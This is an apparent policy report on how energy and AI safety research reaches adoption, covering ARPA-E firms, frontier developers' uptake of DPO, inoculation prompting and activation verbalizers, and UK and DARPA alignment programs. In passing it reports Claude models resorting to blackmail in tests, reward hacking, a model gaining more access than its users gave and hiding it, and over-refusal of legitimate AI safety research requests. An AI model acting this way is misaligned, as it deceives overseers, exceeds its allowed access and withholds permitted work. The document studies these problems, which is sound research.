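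Policy also created customers. In 2021, California's regulator ordered the state's electricity suppliers to buy 1,000 megawatts of zero-emission power that did not depend on the weather or batteries. Fervo Energy has said its power meets this order. It had buyers for all 500 megawatts of Cape Station before the plant produced any electricity. Fervo also kept its federal tax credits when Congress ended those for wind and solar power.

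Those contracts helped Fervo borrow $421 million in "non-recourse" financing, which means the lenders can generally claim only the project's assets if it fails, not the rest of the company's. According to SFNet's *Fervo Energy Secures $421 Million in Non-Recourse Project Financing* (2026), Fervo's chief financial officer said that people had long considered such financing out of reach for the first plant of its kind.

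Cape Station started selling power under contract on September 30, 2026, according to Fervo Energy (2026). The company expects to have about 100 megawatts running by January 2027 and another 400 in 2028. This counts as full adoption because a customer is paying for the plant's electricity.

Fervo's market value fell as its technology came into use. The company was worth about $7.7 billion when it went public, after a year in which it had revenue of $138,000 and lost $57.8 million. By November, with the first unit running, its value had fallen by nearly two-thirds to about $2.7 billion, according to International Business Times' *Fervo Energy Stock Rallies 16% Ahead of First Results* (2026). Neither the money a company raises nor its share price is therefore a good measure of adoption. Fervo still has to show that it can cut its costs enough to make a profit.

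### Natron Energy

Natron had far more help from ARPA-E than Fervo did. Its SCALEUP grant alone was more than three times the size of Fervo's two grants combined. In 2024 it announced a $1.4 billion factory in Rocky Mount, North Carolina, to make sodium-ion batteries. Natron could not find investors for the factory, and the company closed in 2025.

The immediate cause was that nobody would fund the next stage, probably because demand was weak. Grist says that Donald Trump's reelection reduced private interest in electric vehicles and that Natron then failed to secure investors. Natron also had an older problem. In 2021 St. John noted that new batteries had to compete on price and performance with lithium-ion batteries, which large manufacturers such as LG Chem and Panasonic were already producing in huge quantities. Investors had a sound reason to refuse if they expected customers to keep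 choosing lithium-ion.

Evidence of firm orders would help to separate the two explanations. If customers had signed long contracts at a profitable price and investors still refused, the main problem was a lack of funding. A larger grant would only have postponed the closure if few customers were willing to sign, because the main problem would then have been weak demand. The published accounts don't settle which it was, but they contain no sign of an authority gap, in which a customer wanted the batteries but could not get whoever controlled its budget to agree.

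SCALEUP is also too small to pay for factories. Natron's grant equaled 1.4% of the cost of its planned factory. Even the $120 million a year that the Academies recommend for the whole program would have covered less than a tenth of that cost. A bigger SCALEUP could help more companies test a production line, but their factories would still depend on lenders, shareholders and customers.

### The agency's budget

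The administration wants to cut ARPA-E's budget by 43% in fiscal year 2027. The Department of Energy's request keeps staff and running costs at $40 million, so the whole cut would fall on research projects, whose funding would drop by 48%, from $310 million to $160 million. The remaining money would still pay for SCALEUP, one open call for ideas and up to two new focused programs.

Holland & Knight's *Key Takeaways From The U.S. Department Of Energy's FY 2027 Budget Hearings* (2026) reports that Congress has often given ARPA-E more than presidents requested, and that Democrats objected to the new cut at hearings in April 2026. The final figure was still undecided in late November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft of the energy spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*. In October, a House Republican who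 works on the bill had said he expected it to pass before December 11.

The outcome matters for the Academies' advice on SCALEUP. If Congress accepted the administration's total and took $120 million for SCALEUP out of it, three-quarters of the project money would go to technologies ARPA-E had already funded, leaving about $40 million for new research. In a few years, SCALEUP would then have fewer successful projects to fund.

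## How frontier developers take up safety techniques

Anyone can publish an alignment method, but only a frontier developer's staff can put it into that company's production models. Developers publish little about which employees decide this, and more about the tests a technique has to pass. For a few techniques, public documents show the path from first paper to production use.

### Who decides, and what they check

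Several groups inside a developer could stop a technique from being adopted. In 2026 Anthropic published two risk assessments, the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February) and the *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview (April). They describe designing training tasks, monitoring training and auditing the model before release. A new training method affects all of this work, so its inventor probably has to satisfy more people than the inventor of an audit tool, which leaves the model unchanged. Anthropic writes "we" for most decisions, so a reader can't tell whether a researcher, a manager or an executive had the final word.

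*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews about five years of research on people who do responsible AI work in the wider technology industry. These practitioners had limited training, uneven support from their organizations and few tools that suited their daily work. The review suggests that a good method can go unused because nobody has the time or standing to introduce it, though it doesn't show how frontier training teams make decisions.

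An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests what its researchers look for in a new method. AI agents devised post-training methods to reduce ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Human researchers checked that the methods improved safety scores without making the model less capable. They also tested the best method on a model 4.5 times larger and in an audit that used long conversations. That method did better than ideas from experienced researchers, so outside inventors may soon be competing with methods that developers can generate themselves.

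For subtle problems, Anthropic applies a fix only when its staff are confident that they understand the cause. After some Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests, for example, the company took several months to develop a remedy. It has deliberately left some other behavior alone, including whistleblowing, because it hasn't done the analysis needed for a sound fix. An outside method for such a problem could therefore go unused even if nobody decided against it.

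Safety training can also make a model less helpful. Anthropic found that a model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research because an imbalance between existing sets of safety data had trained it to refuse prompts written in a certain style. A developer that has had to fix this kind of problem has reason to ask what side effects a new method will have.

Someone must also maintain each safeguard in a large and changing body of code. Anthropic generally avoids rewarding or punishing a model for what it writes while reasoning, because the model might learn to hide its reasoning. But a coding error gave the scoring software access to that reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a training task), and also affected two earlier models. A technique from outside the company could fail in the same way, so it needs an employee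 who will keep checking it, much as a DARPA result needs a champion in a military service.

Developers can move quickly when they badly want a technique. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company responded to incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, and built and deployed a classifier to monitor them. Most training then resumed, though some tasks stayed paused until staff could review them by hand or finish an updated classifier.

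### Human feedback and its cheaper successor

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, and in January 2022 OpenAI made models trained this way the default for its business customers. These researchers worked for companies that trained large models, so the method did not have to move between organizations. It also made the models much better at following instructions, which gave the companies a commercial reason to pay for it.

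However, the method was awkward to run. A developer had to run the reward model, which predicts people's choices, alongside several other models. The developer also had to generate new answers throughout training and keep the main model close to its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to skip the reward model. The researchers worked at Stanford University, and the US Office of Naval Research funded part of their work.

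Their shortcut, known as DPO, rests on a mathematical fact about the older method. If a model has reached the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to its starting point, the reward of any answer is:

reward = β × log(P/P₀) + C

P is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, and P₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it. β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. C is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out when comparing two answers. The probabilities are therefore enough to predict which of two answers people prefer, without a separate reward model.

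A developer using DPO collects pairs of answers, marks the better one in each pair, and adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P/P₀) for the better answer − log(P/P₀) for the worse answer])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, P equals P₀ for both answers and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the better answer and halving that of the worse one reduces the loss to 0.626. Pairs the model still ranks wrongly cause the largest adjustments.

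Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, conversations and summaries of Reddit posts, using models with up to 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the standard method. By publishing the set of 170,000 conversations that the tests drew on, Anthropic helped outsiders improve on its methods.

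*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), published 14 months after the Stanford paper, reports that Meta used DPO to train Llama 3. Meta also tried the standard kind of reinforcement learning, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta modified DPO to keep training stable. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters, about 68 times as many as the largest model in the Stanford tests.

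In terms of the adoption condition, DPO raised Meta's benefit and lowered its cost while displacing little, because it used the same kind of data for the same purpose. Meta's adoption of DPO is good evidence that a university method with some military funding can reach a major developer within about a year. It is weaker evidence about safety, because DPO trains a model toward whatever the people rating the answers prefer. A company can use it to make a model more honest or just more pleasant to talk to.

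### Inoculation prompting

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests may write code that passes those tests and does nothing else, which researchers call reward hacking. Better tests could help, but writing them can be expensive. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) instead told the model during training that its code should pass only the given test, then removed that instruction afterward. The idea is that a model that cheats because it was told to is less likely to learn to cheat in general.

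They tried this in coding, restaurant reviews, arithmetic and online arguments. In the coding experiment, every training example involved cheating, yet with two of the four inoculation prompts the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. But the wording could matter a great deal. In the arithmetic experiment, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in a sentence about the user's solution made the prompt much less effective.

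The first papers on inoculation prompting appeared in October 2025. By February 2026 Anthropic had reported using it in its "highest-risk settings" when training Claude Opus 4.6. In April the company described it as a backup protection for Mythos Preview. The technique seems to have reached production within about four months, or sooner if Anthropic was using it before publication.

Anthropic employees helped invent the technique and were among Wichers's co-authors, so the company had people who could take responsibility for it from the beginning. Other co-authors came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and from fellowship programs run by Anthropic and by MATS, an independent program that trains alignment researchers. Using the technique mainly requires adding text to the training prompts, which is much cheaper than building a new training system.

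Outsiders had helped to create the demand. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, a forum post, traces the work back to Owain Evans's research group, which helped discover emergent misalignment. This occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Anthropic later found that reward hacking could have a similar effect, so cheating on software tests began to look like a safety problem as well as a nuisance. The post argues that Evans's work spread because it revealed problems that developers could not ignore. This plausibly explains the method's quick adoption, though Anthropic's reports don't attribute it to any one cause.

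Even this easy-to-apply technique interfered with another safeguard. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on known reward hacks, the monitor missed one because an inoculation prompt had described the cheating as permitted. An inventor working on a small model without such a monitor would be unlikely to discover this conflict.

Inoculation also leaves some of the bad behavior in the model. In a second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers could bring it back with a system prompt as short as "You are evil." Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to prevent this by replacing the English prompt with an invented token that users can't type. Holmes works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The two compared their version with others, including gradient routing, which directs learning from bad examples into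 a separate part of the model and then deletes that part. The table gives their coding results for Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model.

| Training method | Cheats with other prompts | Cheats when a user types the inoculation prompt or something close to it | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.5% | 97.5% | – |
| English prompt plus clean examples | 5.3% | 80.1% | 67.0% |
| Invented token plus clean examples | 5.4% | 73.7% | 62.8% |
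| Gradient routing | 2.3% | 2.4% | 32.3% |

Gradient routing protects best, but the model then writes less than half as much correct code as it does with the English prompt. A company that sells a coding assistant would be very unlikely to accept that loss. The invented token keeps most of the coding ability but barely reduces cheating on request in this model. It worked much better on OLMo, another open model, where the rate fell from 80.9% to 10.4%. A developer can't tell from these figures which result its own model would resemble.

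### Looking inside a model, and filtering its data

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to learn how it produces its answers. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, it combined this work with simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and outside testing. In its later report on Mythos Preview, it described the interpretability work on recent models as "limited", so these tools supplement the rest of an audit.

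One tool may have gone from an outside paper to use in an audit in less than four months. In December 2025, researchers in the MATS program published work on activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. According to the forum post on Evans's group, Anthropic based its "activation verbalizers" on that work and used them to examine Mythos Preview in April 2026. In one episode, the model had gained more access than its users had given it and then hid what it had done. The verbalizer's description of its internal activity included "cleanup to avoid detection", although the model had not mentioned this in its written reasoning.

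According to the post, these tools can invent explanations. Anthropic may also have been developing something similar before the MATS paper appeared. Anthropic evidently had "emotion vectors" before they were public, so the dates don't support the post's use of them as another example of quick uptake. Emotion vectors are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to states such as calm or distress. The post dates the paper on them to April 9, 2026, two days after Anthropic's risk report and after the audit that used them.

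Frontier developers can adopt an audit tool more easily than a training method because a failed audit tool doesn't damage the model. If the tool gives a misleading answer, the auditors still have their other evidence.

A developer can filter pretraining data by having a classifier score each document and discarding the most dangerous. If it discards too much, the model may lose useful knowledge, for example of biology. Anthropic reports that for Mythos Preview, it ran its training monitors over the example answers used in fine-tuning and filtered out bad behavior. In tests, a key part of this monitoring detected about 90% of the reward hacks reliably enough to count as severe problems. Developers have long cleaned their data to improve quality, so there is no obvious starting date for measuring how long this kind of safety filtering took to adopt.

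### Why small-model results may not hold

Most outside researchers test methods on models they can afford to train. Africa and Holmes used models with about 27 to 32 billion parameters, which is large for this kind of research, while some of Wichers's experiments used a model with only 2 billion. DPO worked on a model far larger than any its inventors had tried, but other methods may not work at larger scales.

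Safety findings from one model may not hold for a more capable one, even when the developer did the research itself. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models to learn how misalignment arises, and it found that small changes to its normal training did not easily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. But the study it cites used versions of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview's much greater capability "significantly limits our confidence" in applying the findings to that model.

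How well safety training works can depend as much on how people use a model as on its size. The Decoder reported that, in pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful help when using a computer's graphical interface that it rarely or never gave in text conversations. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in that setting. The previous model had a similar weakness, so the company had trained and released at least one model with the problem before identifying it.

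Results can also vary with the training method. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is a small test of reward hacking in reinforcement learning, with arithmetic puzzles that a model can solve honestly or by tampering with the checking software. It found that two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, cheated almost every time when trained with an inoculation prompt, and almost never once the prompt was removed. However, Africa and Holmes cite another 2026 study in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

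Outsiders can give a developer better evidence by testing a method on models of several sizes. If a method reduced sycophancy by 80% in a model with 2 billion parameters, 60% in one with 8 billion and 40% in one with 30 billion, the trend would suggest that it might do little at the frontier, despite the average reduction of 60%. A reduction near 60% at every size would give the developer more reason to pay for a trial. The trial would still be necessary, because only the developer can test the method with its own data, code and newest model.

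### Methods that seem to be waiting

Debate is a well-known alignment method, but there is no clear public evidence that developers use it in production. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Two models argue for different answers, and a human or a weaker model chooses the winner. The method depends on a lie being harder to defend than the truth against an able opponent.

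Compute is one likely obstacle, since a debate requires several long outputs where ordinary training may need one. The judge might also reward the more persuasive model instead of the honest one. And developers may not yet need debate enough to justify the extra compute, because they can already train models on many mathematical and programming tasks that software can mark automatically. These are inferences from how the method works, not reasons that a developer has given.

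Certified robustness offers a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input won't change a model's output. Researchers developed much of it for image classifiers, where an attacker might alter a few pixels. People who attack chatbots don't have to keep their changes small. Africa and Holmes, for example, used an automated search to write an entirely new system prompt, and on two of their three models this recovered part of the behavior they had tried to lock away. A guarantee about replacing a few words would not have covered that attack. The method is therefore probably unsuited to chatbots for technical reasons, which more money or a willing manager would not change.

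A developer may still be using either method, or may have tested it and found that it failed. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier companies' safety practices as often highly opaque. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues analyzed 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five large AI companies and six American universities. They point out that only the companies have the data and algorithms used to fine-tune their models, and that companies increasingly keep research findings internal.

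Even relatively open companies hold back details of training. Anthropic removed passages from both of its risk reports, in some cases to protect commercially sensitive information, though it gave its employees the full text and planned to show it to some outside reviewers. A training recipe can be a competitive advantage, and details of a safeguard can help people get around it, so a developer may say nothing about a technique that works well. It also has little reason to announce that a technique failed, so the inventor may never learn what went wrong.

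*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. This suggests that developers aren't using some of the methods researchers already know about. The finding doesn't show which methods the developers had considered or why they weren't using them.

### Five techniques compared

The times below run from the first public paper to the first production use that a public document confirms. For inoculation prompting and activation verbalizers, that document is a report on a finished model, so the developer must have started using the technique somewhat earlier.

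| Technique | Where it came from | Time to documented use | Did it also improve the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Inside: OpenAI and DeepMind | About 4½ years (2017 to 2022) | Yes, models followed instructions better |
| DPO | Outside: Stanford | 14 months (May 2023 to July 2024) | Yes, with less compute |
| Inoculation prompting | Mixed: Anthropic, Redwood Research and fellows | About 4 months (October 2025 to February 2026) | Possibly, by reducing cheating on code |
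| Activation verbalizers | Outside idea, developed at Anthropic | Under 4 months (December 2025 to April 2026) | Not directly |
| Filtering of fine-tuning data | Inside | No clear starting date | Possibly, by removing bad examples |

These five cases show that frontier developers can adopt outside methods, sometimes within months. Because all five are successes, they don't indicate how often this happens. Three also come from Anthropic's reports, so the pattern may partly reflect that company's willingness to publish.

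The shorter delays in recent years may not mean that developers have become quicker. Language models had to improve before they could benefit from human feedback, whereas Anthropic already had a training system and a pressing problem with reward hacking when inoculation prompting appeared. Anthropic has also reported no loss of capability in the two fastest cases. Gradient routing would be a harder test of whether a developer will adopt a method mainly for safety, because it causes a large loss of correct code.

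A fairer sample would include methods whether or not developers had adopted them. Researchers could take every alignment method presented at a major conference in one year and ask each frontier developer, in confidence, whether it had tried the method, used it in production or rejected it, and why. The answers would show what share of these methods developers had adopted, and would separate methods that failed a trial from those that were never tried.

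## Publicly funded alignment programs and their routes to developers

Several government programs now fund research on alignment and related problems, and some follow the ARPA model. But a grant gives researchers no say in how developers train their models, so each program needs another way to get its results used. The programs' plans for this differ widely.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and on designing systems that don't attempt them. Its initial budget of just over £15 million was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

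By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, and AISI had announced the first 60 grants. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 101 reached the shortlist. The recipients are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The average award is about £450,000.

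AISI picked out three projects to show the range of the work, and they would reach developers by very different routes. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on an optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's numbers during training. Today's optimizers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. The new one follows a known probability distribution, which might let a developer steer training toward safer solutions. To use it, a developer would have to change a central part of its training system, so it would probably ask for strong evidence first.

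LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it. A developer might adopt the data tracking without the rest. In the third project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Policymakers could use some of that work without a developer's help.

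### What grantees can use

Most Alignment Project grants are between £50,000 and £1 million. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if AISI funds them directly. Grantees can ask for computing time from Amazon Web Services and other providers, and for dedicated hardware if their work needs extra security. For-profit companies may receive venture capital.

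AISI's *The Alignment Project* also offers credits for using models through an API, which lets a researcher's software send a model questions and receive answers. This is enough to test how a released model behaves, but normally not to study its internal activity or try out a new training method on it. A grantee can do both with an open model on rented computers, but then has to persuade a developer that the result will hold for a larger model.

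AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to prospective staff, and its alignment team advises grantees throughout their projects. The team's advice could help a grantee choose a more realistic experiment, but AISI does not list a trial inside a developer's training system among the support it offers.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes a similar division of labor. It argues that companies like OpenAI are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theories and unusual approaches. This is a sensible way to generate ideas, but someone still has to test outsiders' ideas on frontier models, and the arrangement doesn't assign that work to anyone.

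### Whether paying means promising

Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the Alignment Project from its launch, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI's grant of $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, makes up roughly a fifth of the fund.

In its announcement, OpenAI does not promise to test or use the results. The company says its money will let the fund support more projects and will not influence how AISI selects them. OpenAI particularly wants to support ideas "that may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap", and research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems.

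AISI largely leaves applicants to plan how their results will be put to use. When asked at a webinar in August 2025 how the fund would make sure its results were practical for regulators and developers, AISI pointed to "actionability", one of five criteria that every successful proposal has to meet. AISI's *How to apply* explains that applicants should describe how their findings will reach the people who could use them, and consider the needs of industry or regulators. An applicant can do this even if no developer has agreed to help. AISI's published rules require milestones and a final report from grantees but place no comparable duty on the companies that help fund the work, though a company could have made a private commitment.

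OpenAI pays into a general fund, so its contribution shows that it values alignment research but not that it wants any particular method. A military department that pays part of the cost of a Pentagon prototype, by contrast, is funding a particular device that it may want to buy.

There is a good argument for keeping that distance. If OpenAI chose the projects, it would have more reason to use the results, but researchers might avoid topics that could embarrass the company or cost it money. AISI's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a company could have a closer connection to certain projects if it wanted one. A commitment to test promising methods after AISI had chosen the projects would threaten independence less.

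The Alignment Project's intellectual property terms remove one possible obstacle. Grantees own what they invent, but the project receives a free, worldwide license that it can pass on to others. The project could in principle let a developer use a method without a new negotiation with the inventor's university, though the developer must still want the method.

It is too early to judge the fund by what developers have adopted. A 6-month project that began soon after the February announcement would have ended around August 2026, and a 24-month project will run into 2028. In February, AISI expected to open a second round in the summer. By August, it said it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it planned other academic grants. A grantee with a good early result may therefore have to look elsewhere for money to test it on a larger model.

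### ARIA's plan for AI with guarantees

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) follows the ARPA model more closely. Its program directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). Its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, used to run a program at DARPA. ARIA has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

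The program's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted stronger evidence of safety than testing can provide. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he argued that a test can reveal a problem, but passing it gives little assurance about situations the testers didn't try. He proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only after a computer had checked a mathematical proof about its behavior.

Suppose a company wants an AI system to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Experts, helped by AI, first build a mathematical model of the grid and write down what counts as harm. Another AI system then searches for a proof that the controller will stay within an agreed limit. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and the controller goes into operation only if the proof is valid. One of Dalrymple's sample limits is, in simplified form:

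P(someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) < 0.0001

If this limit applied to one year of operation, a thousand such controllers together would be expected to cause harm at most once every ten years. The checking program would reject a false proof, so the people who run the grid don't need to trust the AI that found it. But they do need to trust the model of the grid, because if it leaves out the way a certain kind of cable fails, the controller can be dangerous even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models.

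Dalrymple also planned for the possibility that nobody would want the finished system. He divided the program into three technical areas, each meant to answer a common objection.

| Technical area | Objection | Planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can define safety in the real world precisely enough | A language and software for building models, stating limits and checking proofs |
| Machine learning | An AI system with such proofs would not be competitive | A controller that performs better in simulation than one without proofs |
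| Applications | Businesses would use ordinary AI instead | An organization that keeps such a system in regular operation |

After critics urged Dalrymple to make sure the work would be usable, he brought forward the first call for applications so that possible users could influence the tools. These included people who run electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. Bringing the call forward was sound, given GAO's finding that demand at the start matters most.

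He also hoped that, if the demonstrations succeeded, the main players in frontier AI would agree to use their most powerful systems only with guarantees of this kind. His calculations suggested that they might agree if the work took less than 15 years and restricted AI still delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. The plan depended on competitors all accepting the same limits, which is much harder to arrange than a sale to a single grid operator.

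### How the program changed course

ARIA gave up large parts of the plan within two years of the program's start.

| Date | Change | ARIA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Canceled an £18 million award for machine learning | General AI models would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway |
| By April 2026 | Dropped the next call for uses such as grids and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity | AI was advancing faster than expected, and the need for secure software was more urgent |
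| May 2026 | Stopped relying on early international agreement about gatekeepers | Such an agreement had become less likely |

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes how quickly ARIA made the first decision. Applications for the £18 million were about to close when Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams. One suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA then moved the money into the tools. This speed is an advantage of the ARPA model, since a slower funder might have paid for research that commercial developers were about to make unnecessary.

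The objection about applications remains, however, even if AI models improve. A new model may be able to write proofs that would once have taken a specialist team years, but the company running a grid still has to decide whether to let an AI system control it, and a regulator may have to agree. ARIA canceled the call that would have tested adoption on a large scale, so the program will provide less evidence about it in those industries than Dalrymple intended.

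HASH, a start-up and one of the program's teams, works on supply chains for medicines. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their work and identified the most promising uses. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the team is working with industrial partners. Existing projects could run to their planned end, and ARIA said it might extend a few of the best, but teams like HASH could no longer compete for the large second stage they had been preparing for. A funder that changes direction can create a funding gap even for researchers who have taken the right steps to find users.

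In April 2026 Dalrymple became an adviser to the program and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the beginning, took over as director. Because Ammann already knew the researchers, the handover avoided some of the disruption that DARPA programs suffer when a manager leaves. In May 2026 Ammann set out the program's new aim in *Safeguarded AI*, which is to build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce software and other designs with proofs of correctness.

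ARIA hopes that frontier developers will use these tools as well, though it does not name one that has agreed to. Dalrymple argued that the companies are eager for difficult new training tasks, and that writing a program with a proof that it is correct is a good one. Cheating is harder on this task than on ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The tools will be free and might help a developer build a more capable model, which gives developers a stronger commercial reason to take part than the original plan did. But training on this task would mainly teach models to write better proofs, and a model that is good at proving its code correct may still deceive its users.

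By November 2026 ARIA had awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Its call for proposals asked applicants to show that they could carry their work toward large-scale deployment themselves, through a spin-out company, or by getting their code accepted into existing open-source software. In ARIA's current rolling call, teams work in eight-week cycles and a separate group attacks what they build. These attacks should convince potential users more than a team's tests of its own software would.

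Ammann expects the most important uses to come after the program ends, and lists how to bring them about among the program's unsolved problems. Somebody will have to maintain the tools, write documentation and agree on standards. The program has about a year left to find an organization willing to do this.

### What became of DARPA's earlier AI work

ARIA's new plan builds on Fisher's DARPA program from the previous decade, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). HACMS showed that software backed by mathematical proofs could withstand determined attackers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The proofs took so much expert work that they were hard to extend to larger systems, and ARIA is betting that AI can reduce that work. ARIA thus took up DARPA's result years later, in another country, with help from someone who had worked on it.

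Two other DARPA programs dealt directly with the behavior of AI models. Explainable AI (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021 and was meant for people, such as military analysts, who have to decide whether to trust a model's recommendation. Some teams developed ways to highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. In the program's tests, users preferred systems that provided explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for the help to matter.

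When XAI ended, DARPA's contractors collected software and research from the program in an open-source toolkit that anyone could use but no organization had to. The program had also helped fund work at MIT on what individual units inside an image model respond to. Interpretability researchers at frontier developers now ask similar questions about language models, but the similarity doesn't show that a developer adopted a particular result from XAI.

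The Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program began in 2019. It addressed inputs designed to fool a model, such as a printed pattern that makes a camera system misidentify an object. Defenses often seemed strong until someone designed an attack specifically against them, so GARD's researchers built shared tests as well as defenses. They released a testing platform called Armory and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of deceptive patterns in real settings. They also contributed to IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source project that predated GARD and that IBM gave to the Linux Foundation in 2020.

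By 2024 DARPA was passing GARD's results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which helps the armed forces adopt AI. The office could use the tests on military systems without asking a frontier developer to change how it trains models. GARD therefore had a possible government customer, as many DARPA programs do, though this does not show that the tools became part of the office's regular work.

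### A competition that planned for release

DARPA designed its AI Cyber Challenge, announced in August 2023, with practical use in mind. Teams competed to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software, on which hospitals, water companies and many others depend. DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes over two years. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provided technology for the contest, and the Open Source Security Foundation, which works with the people who maintain such software, advised on it.

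The seven finalists had to release their systems as open source. DARPA reported that, in the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws, which was immediately useful to software maintainers. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, then offered another $1.4 million for applying the systems to software used in critical infrastructure.

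Most of the conditions for adoption were therefore in place early. The need was obvious, an organization representing likely users was involved, and the rules required the winners to share their systems. Maintainers could also check and accept one repair at a time, which isn't possible with a new training method. The contest is a good example of planning for transition, but the frontier developers supplied models and did not have to adopt anything. Adoption by those developers is the hardest step for an alignment method.

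### The Action Plan and DARPA's position

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA lead a program on interpretability, the control of AI systems and robustness to attack. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation were to take part. The plan noted that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes it hard to rely on AI in defense and other work where lives are at stake. It gave no budget or starting date and did not identify which developers would use the results.

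The recommendation did not by itself create a DARPA program. In May 2026, Winchell gave the example of using formal methods to verify models, which fits the plan's aims, but a single research topic is not evidence that the joint program exists.

Winchell's position that DARPA works on what commercial AI cannot or will not do makes sense for an agency with limited money, because companies will pay for research that improves their products. It also directs DARPA toward methods that companies have had little reason to develop. A successful result could change their minds if they declined because the research was too risky, but they may decline the finished method too if the obstacle was a demand gap. The armed forces could provide another route by requiring such methods in the AI systems they buy.

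### Who had committed at the start

The table compares the programs by whether an adopting organization was named, involved and committed when each program began. It lists Safeguarded AI's original plan and its cybersecurity work separately.

| Program | Named? | Involved? | Committed to use results? | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Developers in general | Several as funders | No public commitment | First projects under way or recently finished |
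| Safeguarded AI, 2024 plan | Industries, but no single organization | Early teams consulted possible users | No | Main applications stage canceled |
| Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity | Varies by project | Applicants had to show a route to use | Not required | Eight projects funded |
| XAI | Military users in general | People tested the explanations | No | Open-source toolkit |
| GARD | Military users in general | Defense Department as funder | Not at the start | Tools passed to a Pentagon office |
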